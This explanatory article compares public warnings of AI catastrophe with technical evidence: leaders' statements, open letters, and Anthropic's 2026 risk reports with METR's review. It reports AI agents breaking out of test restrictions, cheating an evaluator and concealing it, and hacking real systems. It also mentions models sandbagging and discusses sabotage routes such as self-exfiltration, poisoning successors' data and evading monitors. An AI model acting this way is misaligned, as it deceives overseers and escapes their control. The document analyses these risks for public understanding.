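# Public warnings of AI catastrophe and the technical evidence behind them

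## What separates a soundbite about AI doom from a measured claim?

Some leaders and researchers in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone. Their companies also publish technical documents, mostly about narrower matters, such as how a particular model behaved in one kind of test. Comparing the warnings with the documents requires clear definitions, because people in this debate use the same words for different things.

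### The dangers and their names

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies that train the most capable AI models. They now sell agents as well as chatbots. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. It can write and run software, use websites or hand work to other agents.

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. This includes extinction, but also a world in which people survive and never again have a say over their own future. A catastrophic risk is a danger of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would still recover. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that researchers who worry about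 uncontrollable AI use "existential" for human extinction, while researchers who study harms such as discrimination also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. People who argue about whether AI is an existential risk may therefore mean different things by the term.

One of the two main routes to disaster is misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as forms of misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

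The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer stop. This could happen without anyone intending harm, although someone could in principle instruct a system to escape oversight, which would combine the two routes. More often the worry starts from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. One ordinary cause is that developers train a system by rewarding it, and the reward may be a poor stand-in for what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an agent that earned points in a racing game and learned to drive in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to fetch a coin that always lay in the same place. When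 researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Neither agent was dangerous. For loss of control, a system would also have to be able to get round the people overseeing it, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives it the access to do damage. A racing agent that pursues points meets none of these conditions.

Even the definition of loss of control changed during 2026. The February report reserved the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up, published a brief on the subject. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines the term more loosely as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.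 An agent that slipped its restrictions for some weeks before its developers shut it down could plausibly meet the second definition but would clearly not meet the first.

### Present risk and future risk

Present risk is danger from AI systems that exist now, and future risk is danger from systems that nobody has built yet. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mistaking a claim about one for a claim about the other.

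The labels "near term" and "long term" make it harder to tell a soundbite from a measured claim. Bristow and colleagues object to both because biased algorithms, the standard "near-term" problem, will be around for the foreseeable future, while an uncontrollable system, the standard "long-term" one, could do significant harm within a decade. It is better to ask whether the system exists than how far off the harm is. A system that does not exist today may exist next spring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold a year.

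In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He then added, as NDTV reported, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, especially if it arises when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The two statements are consistent, and a soundbite that quotes only one misrepresents him as either more worried about present models or less worried about future ones than he is.

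### Hype about danger

Hype is public promotion that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports. Scholarly accounts often include the disappointment that tends to follow, as *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) does. This rise and fall in expectations is called the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner drew in 1995 as five stages. An early demonstration attracts attention, expectations climb to a peak, and then products disappoint and interest collapses. After that, persistent users work out what the technology is good for, and expectations settle near what it can do. Many technologies take a different path, and some never recover from the collapse in interest.

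Hype can exaggerate a technology's dangers as well as its promise. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves says that people with the standing to create hype shape what investors and regulators expect of a technology, including its dangers. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Critics who accept inflated claims about a technology can unintentionally help promote it, which is known as criti-hype. VICE applies the idea to AI doom and traces it to an essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech.

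People disagree about whether warnings of AI catastrophe deserve to be called soundbites. Using the label doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the claims are inflated, which a critic would have to show. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who worry about extinction complain that opponents use labels like this one instead of arguments.

### Five questions for any public claim

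A soundbite is a short public warning that leaves out its conditions, evidence or uncertainty. A measured claim includes all three, along with the system and time span it covers. Readers can ask for these five details whenever someone makes a public claim about AI, whether alarming or reassuring.

1. Which system is the speaker talking about: a product on sale, a model inside a lab, or something nobody has built?
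2. Under what conditions would the harm happen? What would people have to do, or fail to do, first?
3. What is the evidence: an incident, an experiment, a chain of reasoning, or the opinion of insiders?
4. Over what time span does the claim hold?
5. How uncertain is the speaker, and does "could" mean one chance in three or one in a million?

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a speaker who gives only the severity has not fully stated the risk.

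### "Could kill us all by the end of the decade"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

The sentence refers only to "AI", so a reader who saw it alone could easily have thought of the chatbot on their phone. Coxon's other posts show that he meant future systems. In the passages that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote of companies racing to "self-improving superintelligence" and of "superhuman systems" that would arrive soon.

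The sentence also gives no conditions, so a reader can't tell whether the disaster would follow from carrying on as now or only if several further things went wrong. Its evidence is the beliefs of colleagues. Those beliefs count for something, since insiders see models before the public does, but a reader can't learn the insiders' reasons from them. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

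Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the same complaint. She wanted the researcher to name projects that somebody could shut down, or times when executives saw that they were losing control of the technology and ignored it. That is a reasonable thing to ask of a man who accuses two companies of irresponsibility, but the answers would not have established his larger claim. Even emails proving negligence would leave open whether carelessness with AI leads to extinction.

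Coxon more or less answered the question about time by naming the end of the decade, which was three or four years away, depending on how one counts. Coxon gave no probability and expressed uncertainty only with the word "could". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the chance is above 10%, but that figure covers the next ten years, up to 2036. A reader who combines the two posts would get "more than 10% by 2030", which neither of them wrote.

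A measured version would have to run something like this:

> The systems on sale in September 2026 pose little risk of human extinction. The concern is AI far more capable than people, which may emerge if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose a company builds such a system before the end of 2030 with training methods like today's. If the system has aims its developers did not intend, and enough access to the outside world to prevent people from shutting it down, it could cause human extinction. Existing agents have broken out of their restrictions and tried to hide what they did, which is evidence for some of the early steps. The step from there to extinction is supported by argument, and no experiment has tested it. The speaker puts the chance at X% by the end of 2030. Some other experts find the whole scenario implausible.

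The X has to stay because Coxon gave no number. The passage is also more than seven times as long as Coxon's sentence, and people are unlikely to repost something that long, which is part of why they write soundbites.

### "AI is only a tool"

Dismissals of AI doom deserve the same scrutiny. A good example is the claim in the July 2025 Brookings commentary that AI models, "even superintelligent ones", are "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes" and do nothing unless people tell them to.

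The tool sentence covers all AI systems, including ones that do not exist, and so applies for all time. It expresses no uncertainty and rests on a view about what kind of thing a computer program is, without any test or observation. Its one condition, that people must give the instructions, is a problem because the racing agent did what its developers had rewarded and not what they wanted. The commentary discusses this problem in the next paragraphs and concludes that building superintelligence without solving it would be extremely risky. The tool sentence therefore dismisses the risk only when it is quoted out of context.

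Events in 2026 showed that calling an AI agent a "tool" tells us little about what it might do. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions between May and July. They communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. People had started those agents, so in one sense they were tools throughout, but no human directed the individual steps. Agents can cause security breaches like these whether or not they have purposes of their own.

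A measured dismissal would specify which agents it covers, what they fail at, and how long the reassurance holds. The same commentary comes close. It found "not a shred of evidence" that the AI agents of the day were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and inferred that there was still plenty of time to solve alignment. Anyone can check this claim later because it names the systems and the task. It aged badly, as fourteen months later Hubinger wrote that AI was improving itself faster than Anthropic had thought. Even so, it was more useful than "AI is only a tool", which no event could contradict.

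### True soundbites and misleading measurements

A soundbite can still be true. "Smoking kills" is true, although it leaves out the dose, the years and the odds. Part of Coxon's sentence is easy to check. Taken literally, it is a claim about what people in the industry believe, and two senior colleagues at Anthropic confirmed within hours that they believe it. The part about extinction may also be true, but the sentence gives readers no way to find out.

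Measured claims can also mislead, most often by being accurate about today's models and saying nothing about the next ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. It drew on evidence from before December 2025, defined loss of control, and warned that the relevant abilities were improving. On that strict definition, the finding arguably still held after the summer, since people did stop OpenAI's agents. But the report had also described the worrying behaviours as rudimentary and observed in particular laboratory settings. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that all three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in training and testing at the time, though some of the systems they broke into were in ordinary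 use. Someone who read the February finding as a forecast for the year would have been misled.

Tests can also mislead because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. The statement "The model did not do this in our evaluation" can therefore be true and still understate what the model would do elsewhere.

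The brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is better than most documents at separating what the incident demonstrated from what more capable agents might do. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. Yet the panel's press release included the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," which fails nearly all of the five questions.

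## What have AI's leaders and researchers said in public about catastrophe?

People warned that machines might take control from humans long before there was an AI industry.

### From Turing to Hawking

In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He gave no date, but said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Samuel Butler had imagined in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

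Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which began as a lecture in December 1959, warned that a fast machine could do damage before anyone understood what it was doing. An off switch would therefore help only if people knew in time to use it. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based this warning on existing checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and that a machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He concluded that people had better make certain that the aim they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

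This is the modern worry about misalignment, with a mechanism and an example. The racing agent that maximized points failed in the same way as Wiener's bottle factory.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), gave an early warning from inside the industry. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction. He said of the risk within a year of human-level AI, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The quotation appears in a collection kept by ControlAI, a campaign group that gathers warnings from prominent people and has little reason to include their reassuring statements.

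Celebrity warnings about AI became more common in 2014. In August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, answering an audience question at MIT, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", called for regulatory oversight, and said that "we are summoning the demon". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had both invested in Vicarious, a company planning to build an artificial brain. Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. In 2017 he and Zuckerberg argued in public about whether AI was dangerous.

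That December, the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about an upgrade to the software he used to speak, and he warned that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself faster than people could evolve. He meant a machine that could match or surpass humans, and he called the AI of the day very useful. The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, kept "could" but omitted "full", which had limited his claim to machines nobody had built. The article also quoted a dissenter, the chatbot developer Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time" but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help, ignore or destroy them.

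### Altman's blog post

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then best known as a start-up investor, published the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People usually quote that line without the sentences around it. Altman thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He found it "extremely hard" to say when superhuman machines would arrive, and wouldn't choose between ten years and a hundred.

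Altman also argued that a machine could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. It might be pursuing some other goal that needed resources people were using. This is an argument by analogy, and Altman cited no experiment, though he recalled from his student days that programs often met their targets in ways nobody had predicted.

That July, five months before he co-founded OpenAI, he made the same point as a joke, saying that AI would "most likely, lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

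### Two open letters in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within days the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

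The letter specified what labs should do but was vague about what would happen if they didn't. It raised the dangers as questions, which can't later be proved wrong because they assert nothing. These ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The labs did not pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement of 22 words. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it called for no specific action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible.

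Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement short on purpose. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks thought a longer text could bury the core message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped that others would work out the policies. This was a sensible way to build a coalition, but readers need the missing details to assess the claim. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included one of them when it specified "advanced, future AI systems", which would have made the statement three words longer.

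The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures from the heads of the three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed, as did Bill Gates. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the new statement had hardly more nuance but did not call for a pause.

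Nobody from Meta signed. Musk didn't sign either, but given everything else he had said, his absence doesn't suggest that he disagreed. The center's list of notable signatories included professors at Chinese universities but no executive of a Chinese company. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

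### Altman before the Senate, twice

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman's blog post clearly meant extinction, but he answered the question about jobs optimistically and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

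Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that he most feared causing "significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not use the word "extinction" in that answer, but two weeks later he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Altman was clearer about policy. Asked for two or three concrete reforms, he proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. When another senator pressed him, he explained that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at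 the time. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) calls AGI "a weakly defined term" for systems that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". Republicans now controlled the chamber, and the chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking European-style rules. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes him as rejecting a broader requirement, that developers vet their systems before release. He said of having a federal agency set technical standards, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."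 Axios (2025) quoted him as saying that "some policy is good, but it's easy for it to go too far".

Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 are partly consistent if the models of 2025 were still too weak to need a licence. But in 2023 he also asked for compulsory tests before release and for an agency that could put a company out of business, and he showed no worry that these would be disastrous. If AGI was closer in 2025, his own reasoning strengthened the case for preparing such an agency.

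His stated view of the danger hardly changed. ControlAI quotes him writing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to digital superintelligence. When an interviewer asked in October whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he said yes.

### Google, xAI, Microsoft and China

Other lab leaders kept warning through 2024 and 2025, though often in a lighter tone. Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In February 2025, according to ControlAI, he said that dismissing all worry about such a powerful and poorly understood technology "seems insane".

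In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because he thought humanity would unite against the danger if it became serious enough. People can unite in time only if the danger becomes obvious while they can still act, and Norbert Wiener had explained in 1960 why it might not.

Musk, who now runs an AI lab, made a hopeful forecast to an interviewer in February 2025 that included "only 20% chance of annihilation". A month later Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to wipe out humanity, and he put the chance at 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years. By February 2026 he thought it was "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in April 2024 that nobody should invent such systems until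 they could prove them safe.

Former OpenAI employees, who had less to lose, made the bluntest statements. Jan Leike, who led alignment work there, left in May 2024 and called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavour". In September 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, said that AI companies' leaders knew superintelligence could kill everyone but that the companies were not taking safety seriously enough. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than the pause letter and called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. The call drew more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

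The views of executives at Chinese AI companies are much harder to determine. ControlAI's list of industry leaders includes none of them. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, debated Musk in Shanghai in August 2019 and said he didn't consider AI a threat. Musk replied that this sounded like famous last words. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was talking about AI taking over most human work within 10 to 20 years, not about extinction. These two statements, made six years apart, are too little evidence to generalize about Chinese firms.

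### "Complete B.S."

The best-known dismissal came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was conceding that the problem might arise one day but arguing that nobody could do useful work on it yet, which was easier to believe in 2015 than it is now.

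In December 2023, Ng described giving GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, then asking it to cut carbon emissions and reminding it that humans cause most of them. Over many attempts, the model never called the function, and it suggested alternatives such as a publicity campaign. Unlike most contributions to this debate, this test involved a specific system and condition. It is decent evidence that GPT-4 would not wipe out humanity because of a clumsy instruction, but we can infer little from it about how a more capable agent would behave over weeks of unsupervised work.

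In a live video in July 2017, Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible", because, he argued, AI would save lives through safer cars and better diagnosis. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In this exchange, neither man gave an argument about whether people could control a superhuman system.

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued against the idea that AI threatens humanity. He called it "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, and in October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* it was "complete B.S." He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, so one side's ignorance of the field doesn't explain the dispute.

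He gives three reasons. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from human evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it. He considers language models a dead end because they lack a real grasp of the physical world. After Leike's resignation, he wrote that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually as they build it, as they did with jet engines.

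Altman's hand-washing analogy is a reply to the point about dominance, because it describes a machine that does harm without wanting to rule anyone. Whether the house-cat remark holds depends on which abilities count. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, but a cat arguably still understood its physical surroundings better. The jet-engine comparison is the hardest to settle. Engineers could learn from fatal crashes because other people were left to investigate them, whereas those warning about AI fear an accident that nobody survives.

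The investor Marc Andreessen went further than LeCun in June 2023, calling the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error" because, in his view, a computer program has no more wants than a toaster. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" out of science fiction. Huang's complaint is about the effects of the warnings, which could harm the industry and still be correct.

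### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

In 2017, according to ControlAI, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why a very advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts by criticising some of the people who share his concern about AI risk. He defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes, without naming anyone, that some of the least sensible voices dominated in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and made a backlash inevitable. The extinction statement he signed dates from the same period but demanded no measures.

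Amodei's essay defines the AI it warns about more carefully than most warnings do. He describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027, and sorts the resulting risks into five kinds: the AI's own aims, misuse by terrorists, misuse by would-be dictators, economic disruption, and side effects of rapid change.

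Amodei argues that AI training is unpredictable and that some of the strange behaviours it produces may be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is inside a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players, or decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. He does not predict either outcome. He thinks people who expect AI to simply do as it's told are ignoring evidence that models have deceived, schemed and cheated. But he also disagrees with those who say that training must produce a hunger for power, because he thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He writes that the odds are good if people act decisively.

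In January, Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. By June, he thought some of that evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that "now the risks are clearly here" and calls for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block models that failed.

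Amodei's phrase "clearly here" refers to risks short of extinction. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could threaten cybersecurity. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". For now he compares AI to aeroplanes and medicines, which can kill many people when something goes wrong. He thinks AI might fairly soon reach a later stage, when it would be comparable to nuclear material and could threaten humanity as a whole.

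His proposal closely resembles the one Altman made to the Senate in 2023. Both call for outside tests before release and a public authority that can block a release.

### Who changed, and what they changed

Few of the prominent speakers reversed their view of whether AI could be catastrophic. They more often changed their minds about when it might happen or what governments should do. Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about AI, said he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He came to expect them sooner and to see the problem as urgent. Altman still held the fear he expressed in 2015 but no longer supported the remedy he proposed in 2023. Amodei also remained afraid, and he asked for stronger rules after seeing a model that worried him.

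Of those who had dismissed the risk, Zuckerberg came closest to changing his mind. In 2017 he had found talk of doom irresponsible. In July 2025, as Meta set out to build superintelligence, he was still far from predicting doom, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Months earlier, Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written that a government crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. He named "omnicide", the killing of everyone, as the worst foreseeable result.

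In November 2023, David Sacks, then an investor, called AGI "a potential successor species". By August 2025 he was President Trump's adviser on AI and wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong.

A person's employer only roughly predicts what they say about catastrophe. Founders of AI labs have mostly warned of it, while the heads of Nvidia and, until recently, Meta have mostly dismissed the warnings, which raises questions about motives. But Hinton became more outspoken after leaving Google, and Musk was just as alarmed before he owned an AI lab.

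The timing of these statements is more regular. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book around the time of their first famous warnings. The 2023 letters followed GPT-4, and Amodei's call for binding rules followed Mythos. Altman retreated on licensing after a change of government in Washington, with no new evidence that AI was safer. The heads of the leading labs had spoken publicly about the danger for years before researchers at Anthropic began giving the public their own estimates of the odds of human extinction in September 2026.

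## What do the companies' technical and legal documents say about the same danger?

In 2026 Anthropic published system cards, risk reports and a stock-market prospectus, all of which deal with the danger its leaders talk about in public. An executive who exaggerates in an interview risks little more than embarrassment, but outside researchers check these documents and shareholders can sue over them. Anthropic didn't write any of them to answer whether AI will kill everyone, so readers have to work out which question each one addresses.

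### System cards and risk reports

A company publishes a system card alongside a new model to show how the model behaved in tests. The topics in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 include chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment when the stakes are high. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of Anthropic's most capable earlier model. Because this conclusion only compares the two models, it reassures only people who were content with the earlier one.

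The card is more precise than speeches usually are. Six days after publishing it, Anthropic corrected a passage that gave a limit of a million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) when the budget had been unlimited.

Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily and still largely decide what goes into them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a company can comply without mentioning extinction.

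A risk report is a company's published assessment of the dangers its current models pose, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Amodei in 2026, Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

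### The argument for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models that existed on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system. When the report came out on 14 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) treated the unreleased system as the main news.

The misalignment danger Anthropic assesses is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, poison the data that trains its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

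To estimate the total, Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether anyone has found it yet and by how widely it would show up. It breaks each kind of risk into three factors:

> risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic had already seen misalignment, with models misbehaving to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hiding what they had done. It rates the expected harm as low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete their assigned work and showed no sign of a larger aim.

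Undetected misalignment is harder to rate. Anthropic calls it very unlikely that such misalignment exists across many kinds of situations, because tests would probably have revealed it. If it did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent the harm. Tests could more easily have missed misalignment that appears only in special circumstances. Anthropic still rates the expected harm from this kind as low, but with less confidence.

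The ratings are words, so they can't be multiplied, and the formula is useful mainly for showing where the argument could fail. The most likely place is the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If the models have that ability, their good behaviour in tests proves little, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail. Its evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning without showing it and at disguising their actions.

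In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs, thinks the claim is probably true for now. But he objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with real covert ability might recognise that it is being tested and hide that ability. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can teach it to leave things out, and the argument depends on models being weak at this.

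Anthropic's second line of defence is monitoring. It argues that a model attempting sabotage would probably have to try many times, that some attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that staff would then catch at least one and stop it. The summer's events make this argument harder to accept. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the July scan missed and staff came across in August. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

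These cases are poor evidence of hostile aims, because the models had been given every reason to treat their environment as a simulation without internet access. They are better evidence that a company can take months to notice such an incident.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it finished the risk report, according to a note in it. It published its review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), ten weeks later.

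Anthropic judged that it could have called the risk very low, but rated it "only low due to increased uncertainty", as Mowshowitz quotes it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, treats the change as an increase in severity. That is fair, but the change partly reflects Anthropic's greater doubt about its own assessment.

### METR's second opinion

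METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

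A model too weak to do serious damage is safe whatever its aims, but only until a stronger one replaces it. Good safeguards are a stronger reason for reassurance because they might carry over to the next model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities, so a year of work on safeguards had not given METR that stronger reason.

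Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

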